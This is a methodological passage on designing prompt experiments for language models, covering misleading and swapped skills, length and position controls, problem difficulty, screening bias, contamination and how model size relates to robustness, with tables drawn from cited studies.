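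The misleading condition also needs to be compared with the correct one, because the false rule sits inside an otherwise sound procedure. With the misleading skill, GPT-5.4-nano scored 46 points higher than its baseline, which makes the skill look very helpful, but 2 points lower than with the correct skill. GPT-5-mini scored 18 points lower with the misleading skill than with the correct one, while the other eleven models changed by between −3 and +4 points.

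Those eleven scores may have stayed stable because the models followed only the sound steps, but there are other possible explanations. Some models may have ignored the skill altogether. A weak model may have tried to follow the false rule but made a mistake before reaching the wrong answer it leads to. Some models also already got many problems wrong, and a false rule cannot lower the score on a true-or-false question that a model already answers incorrectly.

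Three additions to the design would narrow this down.

- Tell each model, in a separate run, to apply the false rule literally and report where it leads. If a model can't do this on command, its stability in the main experiment is no sign of good judgement.
- Add a stronger version in which the false step is compulsory, with "must" in place of "may", and the sound route is no longer available. A model that still gives the right answer has departed from the procedure.
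- Use problems with several possible answers, so that the false rule leads to one identifiable wrong answer. On a true-or-false problem, every mistake looks the same, whether it came from the rule or from a slip elsewhere.

It is best to try the stronger version first on a model outside the comparison. If even the compulsory rule does not change any of that model's answers, the material probably needs rewriting.

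### Names and contents

The name swap and the content swap make most sense as parts of a two-by-two table, with the displayed name across the top and the supplied procedure down the side. These are the changes in accuracy that Hu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-nano, relative to no skill:

| Supplied procedure | Displayed name: Forward Chaining | Displayed name: Contradiction Checking |
|---|---|---|
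| Forward Chaining | +49 (correct) | +43 (name swap) |
| Contradiction Checking | +7 (content swap) | Not tested |

Changing the name lowers the score by 6 points (top row), and changing the procedure lowers it by 42 (left column). Both changes also create a mismatch between name and procedure, which might itself lower the score, so these results don't establish that the procedure matters far more than the name. The only way to measure the effect of the mismatch is to fill the empty cell by testing Contradiction Checking under its own name.

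Call the missing figure $x$. The effect of a match between name and procedure is the average of the two matched cells minus the average of the two mismatched ones:

$$\frac{49 + x}{2} - \frac{43 + 7}{2} = \frac{x - 1}{2}$$

The effect of the procedure, averaged over both names, is

$$\frac{(49 - 7) + (43 - x)}{2} = \frac{85 - x}{2}$$

If Contradiction Checking gained 1 point under its own name, the match between heading and procedure would have no effect, and the procedure would account for 42 points. If it gained 45, the procedure would account for only 20 points and the match for 22, so the content swap would have failed largely because a useful procedure appeared under the wrong heading.

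A figure as high as 45 seems unlikely. The name swap is also a mismatch, and it caused a drop of only 6 points, so for the figure to be that high, the mismatch would have to hurt one procedure much more than the other. GPT-5.4-mini shows the same pattern. Still, adding the missing condition would settle the matter with one more run per problem, and it would show how useful Contradiction Checking is for these problems.

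Before a swap, the name has to change everywhere in both procedures, including in the purpose statement and the examples, or the prompt will contain both names. If one procedure is much longer than the other, swapping their content also changes the prompt's length.

"Content swap" can also mean several different experiments, depending on what goes under the heading:

- Another valid procedure tests whether the gain depends on this particular method or whether any sensible method would do.
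- A corrupted version of the same procedure tests whether the model carries out a wrong step. This is the misleading condition.
- An empty procedure, with only the heading left, tests whether the name is enough to bring back a method that the model learned in training.

The choice of replacement procedure greatly affects the result. Under the heading Forward Chaining, GPT-5.4-nano gained 46 points with the corrupted procedure and 7 with the other valid one. The corrupted version kept nearly all the useful instructions, so it did almost no harm, and a researcher who used it as the only content swap might conclude that content hardly matters. The 7-point gain with the other procedure doesn't measure the effect of the name alone, because that procedure directed the model towards a different method, which could have overridden whatever the name would have prompted. Testing the name alone requires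 a heading without a procedure.

Names do affect model performance in some settings. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered the descriptions of 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, in up to ten steps. Each prompt had two versions, one that kept the descriptive name of the function the model had to write and one that replaced it with the uninformative name "solved". They ran the resulting programs on the original problem's tests. For the three non-reasoning models given both versions, replacing the name lowered the pass rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the kind of alteration.

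The name helped most after repeated deletions had removed most of the description, when the median pass rate was above 85% with the original name and 65% without it. The paper reports that 90% of the text was lost, but its method section describes ten cuts of 10% of the remaining text, which would leave about a third. Ismailov and Asanova argue that the name points the model to a familiar solution, which it can then reproduce from memory. This would explain why the name mattered so much more here than in the skill study, where GPT-5.4-nano was given the whole procedure.

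In some prompts, Ismailov and Asanova reversed the meaning of the task, for example by changing "max" to "min". A higher pass rate on the original tests then meant that more programs had solved the wrong problem. The median pass rate on these prompts was 46% with the original name and 34% with the masked one, so the familiar name made models more likely to miss the change. An experimenter has to decide in advance which answer counts as correct in each condition, and needs a term other than "accuracy" for a score based on the old answer.

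Masking a procedure's name removes information, while swapping it for another procedure's name adds wrong information. A third column in the two-by-two table, with a neutral heading such as "Procedure 1", would separate these effects. If accuracy is the same under the neutral and correct headings but lower under the wrong one, the wrong name does harm. If accuracy is lower under the neutral heading than under the correct one, the correct name was helping.

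### Irrelevant material, length and position

The irrelevant condition can isolate the effect of added text only if it matches the correct material in everything except usefulness. Huang, for example, used a skill about setting up office supplies. It had the same opening and closing markers and the same kind of headings as the data-science skills, and its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) was within 1% of theirs. The text was coherent because random words might have distracted the models in a way that no real skill would.

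| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 68.3% |
| Data-science skill | 67.5% |
| Office-supply skill of the same length | 66.9% |

The data-science skill beat the office-supply skill by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4), so there was no clear sign that its advice helped more than advice about office supplies. The office-supply skill scored 1.4 points below no skill at all (interval −3.4 to +0.6), so length had no clear effect either, even though the full skill raised the average input from 287 tokens to 1,293. If the data-science skill had raised the pass rate, the office-supply control could have shown whether the gain came from the advice or from the extra text.

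An irrelevant text can still hurt performance. When given Problem Formalization, the irrelevant skill used by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano lost 7 points on the logic problems and DSR1-14B lost 10, though unreadable outputs may account for some of DSR1-14B's loss. The skill was closer to the task than a text about office supplies would be, and some models appear to have treated it as relevant. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, reported using it on every logic problem. A text from a distant subject is less likely to contain an accidentally useful step, but models may also ignore it more easily. Testing one irrelevant text from a nearby subject and one from a distant subject would show whether the distance matters. Someone who knows the problems should confirm that no step in either text could help with them.

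Each model family divides text into tokens differently, so two texts of equal length for one model can be unequal for another. The simplest solution is to build the two conditions from the same words. Ma, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Beyond Correct Answers* (October 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. For a question such as whether a cup is to the left of a bowl, a hint restated the roles in three labelled fields: subject, relation and reference object. The swapped hint exchanged the two objects and changed nothing else. The two hints had the same token count in all five tokenizers that the researchers could inspect.

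They also varied the order of the fields in each hint, using the usual order (subject, relation, reference) and two rotated orders with the same labels and values. The table gives accuracy on 48 pairs of images.

| Model | No hint | Correct roles, usual order | Correct roles, rotated | Swapped roles, usual order | Swapped roles, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 71.9% | 79.8% |
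| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | 80.7% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 80.3% |

In the usual order, Qwen3 did 9.1 points better with the correct roles than with the swapped ones. In the rotated orders, the advantage was 0.8 points, so the order of the fields changed the effect of the swap by 8.3 points. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives −4.4 points, and the confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero. A study that used only the usual order would have found a large difference between the models, while one that used only rotated orders would have found a much smaller difference in the opposite direction.

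The two models' order effects no longer had opposite signs on a second set of 48 images. Qwen3's was again positive, at 9.6 points, but GPT-4.1-mini's was now positive too, at 7.0. The second experiment paired its questions differently, which may have contributed to the change. Either way, the direction of a model's order effect on one set of problems is weak evidence about that model in general. Both models also answered with a single letter without writing any reasoning first, so the size of the effect may differ in reasoning models.

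The no-hint condition was essential for interpreting the swap. Averaged over the orders, Qwen3 scored 5 points higher with the correct roles than with the swapped ones, but that gap alone doesn't show whether the correct hint helped or the wrong one hurt. Compared with no hint, the correct roles made almost no difference (−0.7 points) and the swapped roles lowered the score by 5.7 points, so the gap came from the wrong hint. Ma and colleagues had no neutral hint of the same length, so they can't say how much of any change from the no-hint condition was due to the extra text.

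Another of their models, a Llama model hosted by NVIDIA, gained 19.5 points with the correct roles and 16.5 with the swapped ones. Over half of its answers had the wrong format without a hint, compared with about a fifth with one. The model seems to have learned something about how to answer from having a hint, whether or not the hint was right.

The position of the question in the prompt can affect the results. On the second image set, moving the question from before the hint to after it increased the harm from the swapped hint in its usual order by 9.9 points for GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3's change was smaller and could have been chance. The safest design is to keep the order and position the same in every condition, then repeat the main comparison for all models with at least one other arrangement. If a difference between two models disappears in the second arrangement, it depends on the prompt's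 layout and shouldn't count as a general difference in how they use the material.

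## Choosing problems on which every model can move

Problems that are too easy or too hard can hide the effects of even carefully written conditions. A model that gets every problem right at baseline is at a ceiling, so supplied material can lower its score but not raise it. A model that guesses on true-or-false problems is at a floor of about 50%, and confusing it further won't lower its score much because about half of its new guesses will also be right. Qwen-7B started at 48% in the skill study and lost one point with the misleading skill, but that small drop isn't evidence that it detected that the rule was false. A model can still score well below 50% if it consistently makes the same kind of mistake, as the GPT-5.4 models did.

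Hu and colleagues also tested models on a set of 200 easier logic problems, with short proofs and no traps. The table compares the two sets. It lists each baseline, followed by the change in accuracy with the correct skill, in points, and the reliance rate.

| Model | Hard set: baseline | Hard set: change / reliance | Easy set: baseline | Easy set: change / reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | +52 / 56% | 100% | 0 / 0% |
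| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | +49 / 56% | 100% | −1 / 1% |
| Qwen-14B | 57% | +17 / 29% | 100% | 0 / 0% |
| DSR1-7B | 47% | −1 / 38% | 92% | +1 / 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | −1 / 1% | 100% | 0 / 0% |

Eight of the twelve models scored 100% on the easy set with and without the skill, and none of their answers changed. The easy set therefore doesn't show any difference in how much GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-mini depend on the skill, although on the hard set the same skill changed 56% of one model's answers and 1% of the other's. A reliance rate describes a model on a particular set of problems, and quoting it without the baseline accuracy is misleading. The easy set also removed the long proofs and the traps together, so it can't show which one made the skill useful.

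A baseline accuracy halfway between guessing and perfection leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall. This midpoint is 75% on true-or-false problems and about 50% on problems with open answers.

### A ladder of difficulty

A small model and a large one will rarely have similar baselines on the same set of problems. One solution is to use problems from one generator at several levels of difficulty, as the skill study does with its five proof depths. With the misleading skill, the reliance rates of eleven models varied by at least 10 percentage points from one depth to another, so a study at a single depth could have reported quite different figures.

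Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built longer ladders. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team", and the model has to decide whether all of them can be true together. In one family of problems they never can, because the clauses lead from a statement to its opposite and back again. These are the shares of correct decisions on that family:

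| Clauses | Phi4-reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 61.7% | 93.3% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 41.7% | 93.3% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 56.7% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

No row puts both Phi4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-120B in the middle of the range. But Phi4-reasoning at 15 clauses and GPT-OSS-120B at 50 are five points apart, a gap that chance could easily explain because each figure comes from ten logical formulas in six wordings. An experimenter could add a misleading rule at those two levels and compare how far each model's score falls from a similar baseline.

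But the two models then get different problems. A 50-clause problem has a longer prompt and more places to apply a false rule, so a larger loss for GPT-OSS-120B might come from the problems instead of the model. It is safer to run every model at every level and make two comparisons, one at the same level and one at similar baselines. If the results differ, the difference between the models depends on difficulty, and the report of the experiment should include both comparisons.

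Length and difficulty also need to be separated. When Es-sebbani and colleagues added clauses irrelevant to the answer, accuracy fell significantly in three of their four families of problems. A difficulty ladder that only adds text therefore partly measures how well a model handles long prompts.

Researchers should check a ladder before using it, because a model's score may not fall as the problems get harder. Llama-3.3-70B did worst on the shortest problems in the table because it strongly tended to answer that the clauses could all be true. It gave that answer on 88.3% of the problems where they could not. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, 1,000 for each length. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell gradually with length when the prompt used the chat template, the standard wrapping for a user's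 message. Without the template, accuracy peaked at three steps rather than one.

### The screening trap

If a model's answers vary between runs, it can fail a problem it solved at baseline even when the prompt change has no effect. Keeping only the problems it solved at baseline therefore exaggerates any drop in accuracy. Suppose a model solves each of 200 problems with probability 0.6. It gets about 120 right on the first run, and the researchers keep those 120, so baseline accuracy on the kept set is 100% by construction. On a second run with the same prompt, the model solves about 72 of them, or 60%. If the second run had used a paraphrased prompt, this 40-point drop would look like sensitivity to wording.

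Keeping only the failures creates the opposite illusion. Accuracy on the other 80 problems rises from 0% to 60% on the next run, and whatever text the researchers added appears to have caused the improvement.

Most real sets mix problems that a model nearly always solves with others that it rarely solves. If problem $i$ has probability $p_i$ of a right answer, it passes the screen with probability $p_i$ and is then solved again with probability $p_i$. For a large set, the expected accuracy on the next run is therefore

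$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. If half the problems have probability 0.9 and half have 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but accuracy on the kept problems falls to 75% instead of 60%. If the model always solves 120 problems and never solves the other 80, it doesn't fall at all.

This effect is especially misleading when comparing models. Two models can both score 60% at baseline, yet after screening one can lose 40 points and the other none, even if the prompt is unchanged. The gap reflects how consistently each model answers the same problem across repeated runs.

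The remedy is to choose the problems using one set of runs, discard those results, and then run the baseline again along with the other conditions. In the first example, the new baseline and a harmless paraphrase both give 60%, so the accuracy change is correctly zero. Stricter screening does not remove the need for a new baseline, because a model with a 0.6 probability of solving each problem will still score 60% when rerun on the problems it solved three times out of three.

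Rerunning the baseline won't help under greedy decoding, because it will usually reproduce the first run. Baseline accuracy then stays at 100%, and any small change to the prompt can only turn borderline answers from right to wrong. In that case it's better to screen problems with a differently worded prompt, with a model outside the comparison, or by a property of the problem such as proof depth. Thomas and Thomas kept 43 theorems because every model had judged them correctly, which carries the same risk. This is one reason their eight repeats of each question were useful.

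However the problems are chosen, all models should get the same final set. Selecting problems separately for each model, based on its own results, would give the models different tests.

### When the material has to be necessary

If a model already knows a procedure from training, removing that procedure from the prompt changes nothing. The mathematics half of the skill study has this weakness, so the small accuracy changes there can't show that the models would ignore a procedure they needed.

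An invented rule solves this, because the model can only learn it from the prompt. Take the problem "What is 3 ◇ 4?" and two versions of the material:

- "a ◇ b means double a, then add b" gives 10.
- "a ◇ b means double b, then add a" gives 11.

Without a rule, the problem has no determinate answer, so a baseline without the material is of little use. Comparing answers under the two rules is more informative. A model that answers 10 under the first and 11 under the second has almost certainly used the text. A longer expression with several ◇ signs makes the problem harder without changing the rule. The model also can't use the rule's name to recall a familiar method, which makes name swaps easier to interpret.

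A different test gives a familiar sign a new meaning. If the prompt redefines "+" as "double the first number, then add the second", the right answer to 3 + 4 is 10, and an answer of 7 shows that the model kept the usual meaning. This measures both whether the model can follow a rule and how well it can set aside the usual meaning. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used redefined operators in GSM8K+, a variant of the GSM8K set of grade-school word problems.

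The material must be necessary for solving the problem if the question is whether a model can apply a procedure it has never seen, but it must not be necessary if the question is whether advice changes what a model does when it already has its own method. A model could do well on the first test and ignore advice on the second, so results from one don't carry over to the other.

### Problems the model has already seen

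A model may also not need the material because it has memorized the answer. If test problems were in the training data, which is called contamination, a model can appear not to need good advice and to resist bad advice. Contamination confounds comparisons between models because exposure and recall differ by family and size.

Much of the concern is about MATH-500, the source of the skill study's mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none exactly and answered only 2% correctly, and general mathematical skill would not explain the contrast with its MATH-500 results.

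The completion test can flag problems that a model has never seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) ran the test on seven models and counted a problem as flagged if the continuation overlapped heavily with the real text. Short endings produced most of the flags. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was flagged on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25. When the models saw 80% of a problem, even exact matching flagged 6.2% of cases on a competition held after the release of every model tested. Competition problems often end with a phrase like "Find m+n", which a model can guess. With 40% or 60% of the problem shown, exact matching flagged none of the recent problems, so the result of Wu and colleagues still holds.

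To separate memory from guessing, Anand kept a problem flagged as recalled only if models from other families had typically failed to complete it. With 60% of the text shown, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems stayed flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and at most 1.6% for each of the other five models. The larger Qwen2.5 model recalled about twice as many problems as the smaller one, so memory could partly explain a difference in how the two respond to a hint.

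A clean result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Anand found almost no recall in two R1-Distill models, although both derive from Qwen2.5-Math models and the base of the 7B version reproduced over half of MATH-500. Distillation may have removed the ability to recite a problem while leaving some of the benefit of having seen it. Anand calls the finding consistent with contamination that the test missed, but does not claim to have proved it. For Qwen3, Wu and colleagues report memorization similar to Qwen2.5's, while Anand's calibrated test finds very little in two small models.

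This evidence makes MATH-500 a poor choice for comparing Qwen2.5 with another family. It doesn't show that contamination caused the flat mathematics results in the skill study. That study used Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, larger than those in either audit, and GPT models changed just as little.

Contamination may have little effect on how models rank. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the rankings of 47 older public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of those questions. The two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect contamination, since a model deliberately trained on GSM8K test questions fell 17 places. They conclude that contamination mostly raises these models'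 scores by similar amounts.

Uniform contamination is less of a concern for leaderboards than for prompt experiments. It pushes every model's score towards the ceiling, and the prompt material may no longer affect answers that a model remembers. There were also exceptions to this uniformity. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, with an estimated advantage of 16.4 points on the original GSM8K questions.

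New wording or new numbers can remove much of the advantage a model gets from having seen the test problems in training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models of several sizes on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. When the test problems were reworded or their numbers changed, accuracy fell to the uncontaminated baseline at every size. But rewording can also make problems harder. Xiao and Cheng found that even uncontaminated models did about 21 points worse on paraphrased HellaSwag questions, so a drop after rewording needs to be compared with a clean model's drop before it is attributed to memorization.

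### Replacing familiar names with invented ones

Familiarity can help a model even when it hasn't memorised the test question. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve questions about each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same kind. Rules kept each version coherent, for example by requiring the numbers of dead and injured to add up to the total casualties.

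Changing the names and numbers altered the right answer to some questions but not others. The table gives overall accuracy for five of the nine models, and the change in points on each kind of reasoning question.

| Model | Real text | Fictitious text | Answer should change | Answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | +0.4 |
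| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | +1.5 |

All nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers should change, but only three did significantly worse on questions whose answers should stay the same. If the strange names had only made the texts harder to read, scores would probably have fallen on both kinds of question, though the two kinds may also differ in other ways.

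The models rarely gave the old, factual answer, which made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions. Counting such answers would therefore miss nearly all of the effect, and Tighidet and colleagues don't identify its cause. They did find that models passed the real version and failed the fictitious one more often than the reverse, an asymmetry that noise alone would not produce.

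Llama-3.1-8B has the second-smallest overall gap of the nine models, at 1.4 points, but it isn't especially robust. It did poorly on both versions, and it lost about as much as the others on the questions whose answers should change. In a prompt experiment, it is useful to run every condition on both the real and the fictitious versions. If a hint helps one model more than another only on the real texts, familiarity with the subject is part of the difference.

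### The format of the answer

The answer format determines how often a model is right by chance and how often its answer changes by chance. The figures below are for a model that guesses at random, independently on each run.

| Format | Guess is right | Two guesses differ | Changed wrong answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 50% | Always |
| Four options | 25% | 75% | One time in three |
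| Open answer | Near 0% | Near 100% | Almost never |

Reliance rates from different formats are therefore not comparable. The same guessing model would show a rate of about 50% on true-or-false questions and nearly 100% on open ones, without using the material in either case. Accuracy can be corrected for the number of options. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, use Cohen's kappa, which for $M$ options is

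$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/M}{1 - 1/M}$$

A score of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40 on true-or-false questions and 0.60 on four-option questions. This correction for chance does not identify which right answers were lucky guesses.

Asking the model for something that a program can check reveals more. When a model tested by Es-sebbani and colleagues said that a set of clauses could all be true, it also had to supply values that made them true. On one family of 100-clause problems, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B both made the right decision every time, so a yes-or-no score would not have distinguished them. But Llama-3.3-70B gave valid values in only 1.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

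In multiple-choice questions, the options can influence the result. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that models could no longer pick a memorised answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and by 50% on a private set. The larger fall on the public set is consistent with contamination. But models can't have memorised unpublished questions, so most of the fall probably has another cause, such as a tendency to avoid an option that is seldom correct in ordinary exams. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have less of this tendency.

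Open answers are the best protection against luck, but they don't eliminate it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama3.1-8B got one recent competition problem right through faulty reasoning, which would add 3.3 percentage points to its score on a set of 30. Answers can also be too exact, as in some of their random arithmetic problems. A model will almost never match an answer such as 8586.00036544592 in full, so they had to give partial credit for close answers. Whole-number answers from a wide range avoid both problems.

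## Choosing models so that size can be separated from training

A study of size would ideally use models that differ only in parameter count, but developers seldom release such a set. They often distil their smaller models from a larger one, so a difference in performance may come from training rather than size, and testing the models on more problems won't separate the two causes.

### When a size ladder is also a training ladder

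A size ladder is a set of models from one family with different parameter counts. Alibaba's Qwen3 has the advantages of many sizes and a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off, but Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entertain, then Cancel* that its sizes don't share a training recipe. Alibaba distilled the 0.6B to 14B models from larger ones, but trained the 32B and 235B models in a four-stage pipeline that included reinforcement learning.

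Their own results show why this matters. They gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Most listeners would say yes, although "some" is strictly compatible with "all". Similarly, "or" usually suggests "not both". The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the everyday reading with thinking on than off.

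| Model | Training | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | −37.2 | −61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | −21.8 | −13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Full pipeline | −51.3 | −46.5 |

From 4B to 14B, thinking has less effect as the model grows. At 32B, its effect on "or" is more than three times as large as at 14B, although extrapolating from the three smaller models would predict little effect. Either the trend reverses above 14B or the 32B model's different training is responsible, and comparing these four models can't establish which. Kou and colleagues therefore added two pairs of models, each trained with the same recipe at both sizes: OLMo-3-Think at 7B and 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss at 20B and 120B.

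The R1 distillations in the skill study have the same problem, though it is less visible. DeepSeek started the 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, and the 14B and 32B models from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The 7B and 14B models therefore differ in the type of starting model as well as in size. Comparing the 14B and 32B models isolates the effect of size better because both started from general-purpose models.

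Training alone can change a result a lot. Kou and colleagues followed the 7B OLMo-3 model through its published training stages. With thinking off, it chose the everyday reading of "some" on 75.6% of items before any reasoning training, 39.7% after fine-tuning on written reasoning, and 32.1% at the end of reinforcement learning. The effect of switching thinking on shrank from −32.1 points after preference tuning, a middle stage, to −2.6 at the end. Switching thinking on had opposite effects in two releases of Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B, +14.1 points in the earlier version and −12.8 in the later one, although the interval for the second effect just reaches zero.

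Distilled and reinforcement-trained models of equal size can differ just as much. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked models to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. On logical deduction, QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, located 66.9% of the errors, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B located 31.4%. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters located 25.0%. The size of the gap depends on the task, since the two 32B models scored almost the same on multistep arithmetic, at 90.3% and 89.4%. Different developers trained the two 32B models on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to distillation itself.

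### Total parameters, active parameters and unpublished sizes

Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for a given token. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, has 685 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. In an ordinary, or dense, model, the two numbers are the same.

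Models can rank differently by total parameters than by active parameters. Qwen3 includes a dense 4B model and a 30B model with 3 billion active parameters, so the 30B model is larger by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. In the experiment on "some" and "or", the 30B model's changes of −28.2 and −39.4 points were closest to those of the dense 8B model, but one such match is not enough to establish a rule for converting its size to a dense equivalent. The larger gpt-oss model has more than five times as many total parameters as the smaller one, but only about 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). A study should report both counts and repeat its analysis with each. If only one count produces a trend, the finding applies only to that measure of size.

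Many closed models have no published size. Product labels such as "nano" and "mini" can't replace one, because they don't show how far apart models are in size or how sizes compare across generations. Relating size to robustness required a number for every model, so *Fragile Thoughts* assigned 500 billion parameters to Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.2 trillion to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 2 trillion to GPT-5.2 and about 8 billion to GPT-4o-mini.

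The paper describes these figures as estimates based partly on the models' performance, which makes the argument circular. If a model gets a large estimated size because it does well, large models will appear to do well. The paper argues that errors matter less on a logarithmic scale, which is true of small errors but does not remove the circularity. It is safer to leave closed models out of any calculation that uses size. A nano model can still be compared with the mini model of its own generation, as long as the conclusion is only about those two products.

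### What recent studies found about size

Studies of size and robustness reach conflicting conclusions. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in benchmark questions with synonyms. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school-level word problems in nine languages, and in some versions added an irrelevant sentence. The other two studies in the table disturbed the reasoning instead of the question.

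| Study | Models | Change | Reported relation to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostić and colleagues | 23, from 0.3B to 235B | Synonyms in the question | Larger models lose more on MMLU (r = 0.84), less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67) |
| Xu and colleagues | 18, open and closed | New names and numbers, irrelevant sentence | No clear pattern |
| *Fragile Thoughts* | 13, from 3B upwards | Flaws in a partial solution | Larger models are sturdier, mainly against arithmetic errors |
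| von Recum and colleagues | 9, from 1.5B to 32B | Interruptions of the model's own reasoning | Larger models are sturdier |

The MMLU correlation depends partly on the models' starting accuracy. Guessing on its four-option questions gives about 25%, and the two weakest models in the study began at 25.7% and 13.3%, so new wording could hardly make them worse. The table below shows two families from the study, and its last column divides each model's drop in accuracy by how far its starting accuracy was above 25%.

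| Model | Original accuracy | Drop in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

In Gemma 3, the drop in points more than triples with size, while the share lost stays almost constant. In Qwen3, the drop in points shows no trend with size, and the share lost falls. So the strong correlation across all 23 models doesn't hold within both families, and in Gemma it may only mean that better models have more correct answers to lose. Six of the 23 models have no published size, and Kostić and colleagues don't explain how they handled them in the correlation.

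The kind of task may explain why the correlation changes sign. MMLU tests knowledge, and one rewritten question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This removes a useful cue only for models that knew Maslow's term. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and the rewriting left the answer unchanged, so knowing the original term matters less. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions scored out of 50, the smallest model had the largest drop, at 4.0 points. With only 23 models, one or two very small ones can strongly influence a correlation.

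Xu and colleagues report that robustness gets worse with size in Gemma 3 and better in gpt-oss. Their published averages for the version with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence support only the claim about gpt-oss.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.9% | 30.0% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0% | 34.4% | 45% |
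| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9% | 32.1% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3% | 49.4% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6% | 54.6% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0% | 52.3% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.1% | 70.4% | 11% |

All three Gemma 3 models lose about 17 points, which is a smaller share of the original accuracy for the larger ones. A different way of averaging across languages might explain the discrepancy. The clearest contrast in the table is between generations. At 27B, Gemma 3 loses 24% of its accuracy and Gemma 2 loses 45%, a bigger gap than between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Thinking also differs between the families. Xu and colleagues switched thinking off where they could, but gpt-oss doesn't allow that, so they ran it at its lowest thinking setting.

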